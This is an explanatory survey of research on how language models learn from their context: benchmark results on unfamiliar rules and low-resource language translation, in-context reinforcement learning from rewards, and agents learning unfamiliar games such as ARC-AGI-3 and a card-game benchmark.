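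Scores depended heavily on how the model had to use the knowledge. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, where the answer usually depends on finding the right provision. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which involves weighing evidence and deciding which principles matter. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the difference was more than 25 percentage points. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalisms, even though the context stated the rules.

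Many failures had little to do with difficult ideas. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its unsuccessful answers, misapplied something in 62% and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. Many answers contained more than one kind of error. In one task, the context was the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material with a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the documentation contained no such command. But its proposed alternative left out the required request for airspace clearance, as well as the drone's number and destination.

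*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements from CL-bench and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its context. Nearly three quarters were stated outright. Twelve existing methods for helping models use their context improved little on giving them all the material. More reasoning didn't help much either. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high effort.

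A low score on CL-bench is weak evidence that a model can't learn unfamiliar rules, because the model may have learned them and then overlooked one requirement out of seventeen. A solved task is better evidence of learning, but mainly of learning new facts and rules. Dou and colleagues say that only the knowledge is new, and that the model uses reasoning ability it already has.

### Training a model to use what it reads

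If models often overlook or misapply what they read, training might help them use it better. Dou and colleagues suggest training them on documents full of unfamiliar knowledge, paired with tasks that depend on those documents. Dong and colleagues had already done something similar with tables of numbers, and Šnajdr and colleagues tried it with languages.

Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained on about 23,600 sentence pairs from eleven languages and dialects. Four of the eleven were varieties of Romansh, which the models translated into German. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, sentence pairs and, where available, grammar passages.

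The researchers compared two ways of training on these prompts. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct translation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and then a translation, and the reward was the translation's chrF score. The model made several attempts at each prompt, and training made the better ones more likely. The reasoning was not rewarded, so the model could use the material in whatever way led to good translations.

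The tests covered the four Romansh varieties from training, two other varieties, and five languages unrelated to them that were absent from this training: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. These are the average chrF scores for Qwen3-4B, with and without the reference material in the prompt:

| Training | Material | Romansh, trained | Romansh, other | Five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
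| None | Yes | 34.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 60.2 | 54.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 51.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 |
| None | No | 21.5 | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuning | No | 46.4 | 42.4 | 13.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 30.5 | 36.9 | 11.9 |

Fine-tuning worked best for Romansh. Much of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the material, so the model had evidently stored a good deal of Romansh in its weights. But on the unseen languages, the model did worse than before training, and it did worse with a dictionary than without one.

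Reinforcement learning on the training languages also raised translation scores on the unseen languages by 8.5 points. This improvement depended entirely on giving the model the dictionary entries, sentences and grammar passages. Before training, this material raised scores on the unseen languages by about 5 points. Afterwards it raised them by about 15, although the model translated slightly worse without the material than it had before training. If the training had only taught the model to present its answers properly, scores without the material should have risen too.

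For Llama-3.2-3B, the gain from having the material rose from about 7 points to 12. Its score without the material also rose by 4 points, so part of its improvement must have come from something else.

One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the material, the model trained by reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", and the fine-tuned model translated it as "Rustam wants to wash his hands." Without the material, the first model produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is fluent but gets only the name right.

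Training can thus improve a model's ability to learn from its context, while the particular skill still comes from the context. In the earlier notation, training on contexts about other languages changes θ to θ′. With the new weights, the model makes better use of a context C that describes Kalamang, but the weights themselves contain little or no Kalamang. Šnajdr and colleagues call this ability to learn from context a meta-skill. Another of their experiments separates the contributions of training and context. The untrained model scored 26 for translation into Kalamang. A model trained without reference material but given it at test time scored 28. Training with the material raised the score to 35, but removing the material at test time lowered it to 17.

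Pei and colleagues had less success teaching models to write the step-by-step analyses that had helped with Xibe and Chintang when placed in the context. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first filled in the blanks in the analyses using the correct translations. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the finished analyses, then used reinforcement learning to reward good translations, correct partial translations and the right format.

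The results for Qwen3-8B include chrF scores and ratings from 0 to 100, which a language model gave for how well each translation preserved the meaning:

| Method | Chintang, chrF | Chintang, rating | Xibe, chrF | Xibe, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.8 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuned on translations only | 23.6 | 28.7 | 23.9 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuned on analyses and translations | 25.1 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 35.7 |
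| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Untrained, with an analysis in the context | 31.2 | 45.6 | 27.8 | 43.2 |

All the models received dictionary entries and the relevant grammar rules. Putting an analysis of the test sentence in the context helped far more than training on thousands of words of analysis of other sentences. The trained models often misread sentence structure or chose the wrong meaning of a word, and reinforcement learning made little difference. The test sentences were new, but they came from the same two languages as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the ability would carry over to a third language.

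The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why reinforcement learning helped in only one of them. Šnajdr and colleagues used eleven languages and dialects and did not prescribe how the models should use the material. Pei and colleagues had roughly 2,600 training sentences from two languages, required a fixed style of analysis, and started from models they had already fine-tuned. Starting from fine-tuned models may have hurt their results, since fine-tuning badly affected the use of unfamiliar material in the other experiment. Pei and colleagues also acknowledge that their models made too few attempts per sentence to explore many possible analyses.

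Even the successful training gave little evidence that a model can learn to apply grammatical rules, because the grammar passages contributed so little to the Kalamang translations. However, Šnajdr and colleagues cite earlier work on constructed languages in which training on step-by-step reasoning greatly improved learning from grammatical descriptions, but the improvement carried over poorly to more complex grammatical features.

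## Learning from rewards in the context

A reward measures how well a model did but, unlike rules or worked examples, doesn't show it what to do. If rewards alone were enough, a model could learn tasks for which nobody has written a manual or collected answers. In-context reinforcement learning means improving from past attempts and their rewards without changing the weights. Researchers use the term for two kinds of system. Some train a separate network on many records of trial and error so it can learn from rewards in new tasks. Others take an ordinary language model and paste its earlier attempts and scores into the prompt.

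### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a learner observes its situation, or state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that is higher for better results. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards often count for less:

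return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return. To find a policy with a high return, the learner must explore, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. Exploring often lowers the reward at first, because many untested actions are worse than the best known one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy by adjusting the weights. In-context reinforcement learning adds each attempt to the context instead. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context before attempt t as

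C_t = (φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1})),

where τ₁ is the trajectory of the first attempt, r₁ is its reward, and φ is the format in which the software writes them down. The simplest format is the full record of the attempt followed by a line such as "Reward: 0.6". The policy is then p(a | s, C_t; θ), the earlier formula for in-context learning with an action as the output. C_t contains the attempts as well as the rewards, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the rewards.

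### Two options and six attempts

Suppose an agent can choose between two options, A and B, and its context records six attempts. It tried A five times and succeeded three times, and it tried B once and succeeded. If it picks the option with the highest success rate, it compares 3/5 = 0.6 with 1/1 = 1 and chooses B. If it ignores the rewards and copies how often it chose each option before, it chooses A five times out of six.

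If we flip the rewards, every success is recorded as a failure and every failure as a success. A's average becomes 2/5 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0, so the first agent switches to A. The second agent behaves as before. Flipping the rewards is therefore a good way to test whether an agent uses them.

Choosing the option with the best average is crude, since a single success is weak evidence about B. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, the probability that B is better than A is 9/14, or about 64%, so the method usually picks B but keeps testing A. An agent could also copy only the attempts that succeeded, of which three were A and one was B.

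| Agent | Chance of choosing B | Chance after flipping the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best average | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 64% | 36% |
| Copies all attempts | 17% | 17% |
| Copies successful attempts | 25% | 0% |

The last agent never compares A with B, yet it still depends on the rewards, because they determine which attempts it copies.

### Imitating the process of learning

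Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained networks at DeepMind to imitate the process of learning instead of a finished skill. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its whole history on each one, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict every action in these histories by minimising

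loss = −Σ log p(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t; θ),

where h_{t−1} is the history so far and o_t is what the agent observes now. Play gets better over the course of each history. To predict the next action well, the network therefore has to predict slightly better play than it has just read.

In one test, Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and earns a reward whenever it stands on an invisible goal square. An episode lasts 20 steps. In a new room, the network began with an empty context, and its reward per episode rose as its own attempts filled the context. A harder version hides a key and a door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The network had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training but became nearly optimal on a mostly unseen set. Laskin and colleagues also trained a network on expert play alone. In most environments it failed to explore or improve, because its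 training data didn't show an agent learning.

A test with ten options gives the best evidence that the network used the rewards rather than just recalling its training. 95% of the time, most of the rewards were under odd-numbered options during training and under even-numbered options in the test. The network still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned to imitate. If it had only remembered where rewards usually were, it would have kept choosing odd numbers.

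Algorithm Distillation can learn faster than the algorithm it imitates. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the histories, the network learned to improve in bigger steps and needed fewer attempts, though the original algorithms reached slightly higher scores in the end. Its main weakness is the length of context it needs. In-context learning began to appear only when the context held about one whole episode, and the best results required two to four. Contexts that long are practical when episodes last 20 or 50 steps, but most tasks of practical interest have much longer episodes.

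### Predicting the best action

A network that imitates gradual improvement may improve more gradually than it has to. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed the training target. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer combines a set of interactions from one task with a state from the same task and the best action in that state. The interactions can be random or unskilled. The network learns to predict the best action a* from the state s and the first j interactions, D_j:

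loss = −Σ log p(a* | s, D_j; θ).

The researchers have to know the best action during training, but in a new task the network gets only interactions and rewards. It can read an existing record of them or start with an empty context and collect its own. At first it has too little evidence to identify the best action, so it spreads its probability over several. Sampling actions from those probabilities makes the network explore, although no one trained it to. In the two-option example, a network with the right probabilities would choose B 64% of the time, as Thompson sampling does. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of their method is equivalent to a general form of Thompson sampling if the network fits its training data perfectly.

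On problems with five options, the trained network matched Thompson sampling. When it had to choose from an existing record, it did better than picking the option with the highest average, which can be due to luck when an option has rarely been tried. In a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave the network records of random wandering that had earned an average of 1.1 points. Using these records, it earned an average of 61.5 points on goals that had not occurred in training. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random records because it was trained to do somewhat better than the record rather than as well as possible.

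The network could also outperform the method that produced its training records. In one experiment, the options shared features, so a result for one option also gave information about the others. The records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this information, but the network learned to use it.

The method needs the best actions for training, but for many tasks nobody knows them. Lee and colleagues found that actions from another agent, trained by reinforcement learning, worked almost as well. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the method as one case of a broader scheme in which one algorithm collects the experience and an expert supplies the actions to imitate.

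### Larger trained networks

These early networks learned in small rooms and simple games of chance. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the heating of buildings. They kept 46 other tasks for testing. Their first Vintix model, from 2025, used Algorithm Distillation and did well on its training tasks but not on unseen ones.

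On the scale used to score Vintix II, 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the level of the agent that supplied the demonstrations. With up to 2,500 steps of demonstrations in its context, Vintix II scored 102% on unseen driving tasks and 92% on unseen tasks in a building climate control simulator. When it started with an empty context and learned only from its own attempts, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but worse in two robotic manipulation domains.

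In some domains, Vintix II may have had little left to learn from rewards. On the training tasks, it came close to the demonstrator's level in its first episode in four of the ten domains, before it had much experience to draw on. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such networks are good at using what they have found but still explore poorly. Vintix II also can't move to an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions has its own input and output layers.

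Storing all the experience is another problem. In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) worked out how much context a transformer needs to reproduce the first steps of temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future rewards from experience. Reproducing those steps exactly can require a lot of memory, but in one task, accepting an error of about 0.01 made the context 88.7% smaller than the statistics the ordinary algorithm stores.

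Lee and colleagues' proof assumed a perfectly trained network, but real networks are not perfectly trained. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, looked for two signs of correct Bayesian reasoning. First, the order of the attempts should not matter, since the six results for A and B carry the same information in any order. Second, if a network gives B a 64% chance and then simulates further attempts from its own predictions, its later estimates should still average 64%.

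The Decision-Pretrained Transformer and two variants failed every test of the first kind. The tests of the second kind require a network to simulate results, which the original can't do because it doesn't predict rewards. The two variants can, but they failed all but two of these tests. Redesigning the network to ignore order did not fix the other failures. Yet in some settings the variants made decisions about as good as those of Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 samples per test and could detect even slight errors, so the failures don't mean that the networks reason badly. But since the variants could fail these tests and still decide well, good decisions don't prove that a network uses the mechanism Lee and colleagues described.

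### Sorting messages with rewards alone

Ordinary language models have had no special training on histories of trial and error, so it is less obvious that rewards in a prompt can teach them anything. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with the five classification datasets that Bertsch and colleagues had used for many-shot learning. The model reads customer messages in turn and picks a category for each. It is then told whether it was right, but not the correct category if it was wrong. The researchers measured progress on 500 separate messages.

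With Banking-77, the feedback "correct" gives the model a complete labelled example, while "incorrect" rules out only one of 77 categories. Keeping failures in the context even harmed learning. The models hardly learned when the context contained all earlier attempts, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved on every dataset when the software discarded the failures and raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random.

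However, the improvement was unstable, and accuracy sometimes collapsed before recovering. Monea and colleagues made it steadier by including each past success in a message with a probability of 10%. After 1,000 successes, each message would contain about 100 of them, selected afresh. An unlucky selection then affects only one answer, and the variation makes the model more likely to try other categories, so the software no longer needs the high temperature. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Banking-77 rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, although the only labels it saw were ones it had guessed itself. Larger models reached higher accuracy and tended to be more stable on the harder datasets.

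When Monea and colleagues removed or reversed the rewards, the models did hardly any better than without examples. The models also learned something when the category names were replaced with meaningless ones such as "label_1043". In Clinic-150, a random guess is right one time in 150, so guessing on 10,000 messages would give only about 67 correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, and it did not improve at all without rewards. As with Pan and colleagues' arbitrary labels, the model must have learned in context which label went with which kind of message.

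In the best versions, however, the software used the rewards to decide which attempts entered the context, and the model then read a list of correct examples, as in ordinary many-shot learning. This is like the agent in the table that copies only successful attempts. The system as a whole learned from rewards, but the model didn't have to weigh good results against bad ones. When the context included failures, the model learned less, even with the more stable method. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to learn from them.

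### Repeated attempts with scores

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) made the bolder claim that language models can carry out reinforcement learning in the prompt when their only feedback is numbers. Their software keeps all earlier attempts at a problem, good and bad, with their rewards, and adds an instruction before each new attempt. In one version, the instruction alternates between trying something different from all earlier attempts and giving the best answer in light of the rewards. In another, the model chooses which of the two to do.

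In the Game of 24, a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. Song and colleagues gave 100 such puzzles to GPT-4.1, which also rated its own steps from 0 to 3 by how likely they were to lead to 24. Within 50 attempts per puzzle, the model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once with alternating instructions, and 84% when it chose for itself. When it answered each time without seeing its earlier attempts and the best answer was kept, it solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model comments on its earlier attempts in words, solved 47% and 44%.

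Song and colleagues also tested their method on four-paragraph short stories in which each paragraph had to end with a given sentence. A language model judge picked these stories over Reflexion's in 59% of cases and over Self-Refine's in 86%. In ScienceWorld, where an agent uses text commands to run simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini with their method finished about 20% ahead of the other methods.

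The results in competition mathematics were more mixed than Song and colleagues' summary suggests. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% of problems from AIME, an American competition, in a single attempt. It reached 46.7% with rewards and 43.3% with Self-Refine. In its reasoning mode, it did slightly worse with rewards (80.0%) than with Self-Refine (83.3%). Microsoft's Phi-4 did equally well with rewards and with Reflexion.

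To test whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues set them all to zero in one experiment. In another, they removed the rewards and always asked the model for a different answer. Both changes lowered the best scores. The second result rules out the explanation that the model only tried more varied answers until one happened to work. They also found that about 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B attended either more or less to answers with high rewards, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

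It is less clear that the model learned a skill. The software kept attempts at only one puzzle in memory and started afresh with the next. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 might have found the answer to that puzzle without getting any better at the game, and Song and colleagues did not test whether it had improved. The rewards also came from GPT-4.1 itself, so the model received no new information from outside. The method helped it find answers that it could already recognise as promising.

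In another experiment, the reward did bring in outside information. The model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training had ended, and the reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt contained. The model's score kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores of other methods soon levelled off. The model must have gained information from the rewards, much as a player does from hearing "warmer" and "colder". But such a score can also rise just because an answer contains more words, and finding the wording of one abstract is not a skill that carries over to another.

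### What happens when the rewards are wrong

Kwon and colleagues tested the role of the rewards more directly by changing them while keeping the format of the context the same. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which the reward was the share of automatic tests a program passed. The model attempted each problem repeatedly, with its earlier attempts in the context. The rewards were true, random, absent, or flipped so that the best attempt had the worst score.

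In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 40 problems from both programming sets and 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. It did clearly better with past attempts than without them under all four conditions. In programming, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, but still far better than with no context. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones on MBPP+ and 0.005 higher on HumanEval+. Both differences were well within the range of chance, but the uncertainty was large enough to hide a real advantage of up to about 0.1.

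As the model's attempts differed between conditions, so did the contexts that built up. In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues therefore gave each model a fixed set of five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. They ran six models on 60 programming problems each, which makes 360 pairs of a problem and a model, and sorted the pairs into three groups. A pair counted as sensitive to reward if the model improved with the true rewards and did better with them than with either random or flipped ones:

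| Model | Improved, sensitive to reward | Improved regardless of reward | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 2 | 17 | 41 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2 | 35 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 37 | 21 |
| All | 14 | 133 | 213 |

The commercial models improved much more often than the small open ones, but hardly ever because of the rewards. If this pattern continues, larger models would make better use of their past attempts without learning more from the rewards.

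The count of 14 probably understates how much the rewards matter. If rewards made no difference and no scores were tied, the true rewards should have beaten both alternatives by chance in at least a third of the 147 improving pairs. They did so in about a tenth, so ties were probably common. For example, a model may have solved the problem under every condition, in which case the tie is no evidence about the effect of the rewards. In a similar breakdown of the first experiment, where the context grew, rewards made a difference in up to half of the improving MBPP+ problems.

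### Copying earlier attempts

If the rewards contributed so little, the attempts themselves must have had some other effect. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its own earlier programs and counted how often it wrote one of them again. They ignored superficial differences such as layout. Even without seeing the programs, the model reproduced one of the ten 16.3% of the time, since it tends to write similar code for the same problem. Seeing them raised this to 34.3%:

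| Context | Copies any of the ten | Copies the worst | Copies the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without rewards | 34.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Programs with true rewards | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| All programs marked as failures | about 27% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Instruction to try something different | about 30% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Written lessons instead of programs | about 12% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

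True rewards made the model copy the worst program a little less and the best one more. But it still copied the worst program over three times as often as it would have written that program without seeing it. A program's position in the context affected copying more than its score did. When the best program came last, the model copied it 13.2% of the time.

Kwon and colleagues measured how likely the model was to write the worst program again. Adding a reward to the program had at most 14% as much effect on this likelihood as showing the program at all. By the same measure, the difference between a true reward and a flipped one was about 27%. The model behaved mostly like the agent that copies all its attempts, but the rewards had some influence.

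The attempts did not need to be correct, either. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with attempts from an earlier run, 0.243 with their lines of code shuffled, and 0.242 with an inserted error that stopped the programs from running. This resembles Min and colleagues' result with random labels. But attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. In ScienceWorld, attempts at another task worked almost as well as attempts from an earlier run at the same task, so relevance may matter less there.

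### Which claims hold up

Networks trained to learn from rewards in their context can do so. They adapted to new goals and, in one test, to rewards distributed in the opposite way from those in training. So far, this ability works only within the kinds of task they trained on, and it does not follow the exact Bayesian procedure that the theory describes.

It is well established that past attempts can improve an ordinary language model's later ones. Rewards clearly help when software uses them to choose which attempts the model sees. Monea and colleagues got their best results this way, and Kwon and colleagues found that a context with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one with the lowest-scoring attempts. However, there is little evidence that an ordinary model can work out a better policy by comparing raw attempts with their scores, which is what the phrase "reinforcement learning"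 suggests it does.

Without correct rewards, learning stopped for Monea and colleagues but continued for Kwon and colleagues. The difference in tasks could explain this. To sort new messages, a model has to apply its earlier labels to them, and most of its early labels are wrong. In contrast, a programmer who returns to the same problem can reuse parts of a failed program. The form of the reward may also matter. Monea and colleagues told the model in words whether it was right, while Kwon and colleagues mostly used numbers. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the rewards hurt performance more, which suggests that the model interpreted the words better than the numbers.

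Kwon and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Song and colleagues, who found that performance fell when they removed the rewards. Song and colleagues used larger models in their main tests and gave rewards for individual steps in some tasks. They also reported the best score so far, whereas Kwon and colleagues mostly reported the average or current score. A small effect of rewards on each attempt could add up to a larger difference in the best of 50 attempts.

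Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, and they note that models with more than 100 billion weights remain untested. Their main conclusions also exclude methods that first turn attempts into written lessons, such as Reflexion. In the one run they report on ScienceWorld, Reflexion did about as well as raw attempts with true rewards. Written lessons also stopped the copying in the programming test. A model can learn what to change from a lesson such as "the program fails on empty lists" but not from a score of 0.6, though it has to work out the right lesson first.

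## Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

An agent acting in an environment can see what each action does, not just a score for the attempt. If it presses a key and a block moves, it has to work out what that means about the rules, then choose what to try next. Two tests from 2026 measure this kind of learning in games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Two months earlier, leading models had played an obscure board game 30 times in a row without improving.

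### Games without instructions

A studio at the ARC Prize Foundation designed 135 games for *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) and kept 110 of them private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between turns. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do, what the shapes represent or what its goal is. In the official runs, it is told only that it is playing a game and should win. Random play sometimes completes the first level, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

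The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on very general knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide. They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check that two games differed from each other, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar.

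Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them completed. It therefore reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, although the average person would score lower.

The score compares the number of actions that the agent and human players needed for each level:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. If that figure is 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that completes all five, using twice the human number of actions on each, scores 25%. An agent that matches the human figure on the first level and completes no others scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

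When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. All three would have scored much higher by completing the easy first levels efficiently. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score by July was only 7.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time Astra came out in September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

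### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses on 55 non-public games. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
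|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in both columns, so the large difference came from how the software managed the model's context. With the standard harness, the score also depended heavily, though not consistently, on how much the model reasoned. When the software preserved the model's reasoning, even the lowest reasoning setting came close to a perfect score. Astra could evidently work out nearly all of the games, but it often lost track of something when it had only its own notes.

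With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Astra was much more expensive than the human players, though, with its best run costing about $18,800, or $340 per game. The human players received about $13 per game they tried and another $5 for each one they completed.

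Astra's notes show some of what it had learned. In one game with coloured parts of adjustable length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It listed which cell to click for each operation, for example "rotate=(49,18)". In another game, it recorded its position and that it was carrying nothing and facing west. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

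In a third harness, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

This is strong evidence that Astra learned something new in context. The games were private and unlike existing ones, so it had to discover their rules while playing. It also had to apply those rules in later levels it had not seen, so repeating moves that had worked was not enough. But the rules were facts about one game, like the meaning of the column "vrf" in the database task from Asawa and colleagues. Astra probably got most of its skill at forming hypotheses, tracking objects and planning from training. The scores don't show whether playing many of these games made it better at learning the next one.

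Earlier models could also discover such rules with help. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, in which a model writes each game's mechanics as a program, tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 95.4%. The public games are easier, and Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80, counting only the better result. But the reruns alone can't explain such a large improvement. The models had most of the necessary abilities, and people supplied the method that Astra later used without such guidance.

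A method that works in some games can fail completely in others. In one of the foundation's experiments, a harness built by researchers who had seen three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and goals and involve no chance, and ARC Prize says they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

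### Replaying a board game

In the other test, the agent gets the rules at the start and has to learn to play well. The test uses Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The research group Epoch AI chose it because it requires little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the agent has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and it can keep notes. It plays the first five days of the story repeatedly and has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. Only the last few playthroughs count, so it can experiment in the earlier ones.

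One playthrough takes an experienced human two to four hours. At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play up to 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but they did so from the start, and Epoch found no evidence that they learned better from practice.

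The models made the same tactical mistakes throughout. In this game, each point of "fatigue" removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and lasts about 15 rounds per day, while a random player takes 3.5 points per round and lasts about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, because they often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue.

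The models also explored too little. Players build a deck of 24 cards before they start, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Each model's favourite type made up 50% to 100% of its playthroughs meant for exploration. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2, an older model.

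Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide, based on an experienced player's advice, that contained the lessons they had failed to learn. The guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models must also have had trouble applying good advice. A later guide with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions helped more. Similarly, most models in the translation experiments did better with an analysis of the sentence than with the rules alone.

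### How much practice adds

The launch results came from only one to three runs per model. Later in July, Epoch AI increased this to at least ten and introduced a better measure, the "ablated learning score":

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of two playthroughs in a run of two

In the short run, the agent is told that it has to do well immediately. If it achieves 9 objectives in that run and 13 at the end of a long run, its learning score is 4. Both numbers are the better of two attempts, so luck should raise them about equally. The score resembles the gain used by Asawa and colleagues, but the short run also allows notes and a little practice, so the score measures what the eight additional playthroughs contribute. For the July models, this contribution was about zero or negative, which supports the original finding.

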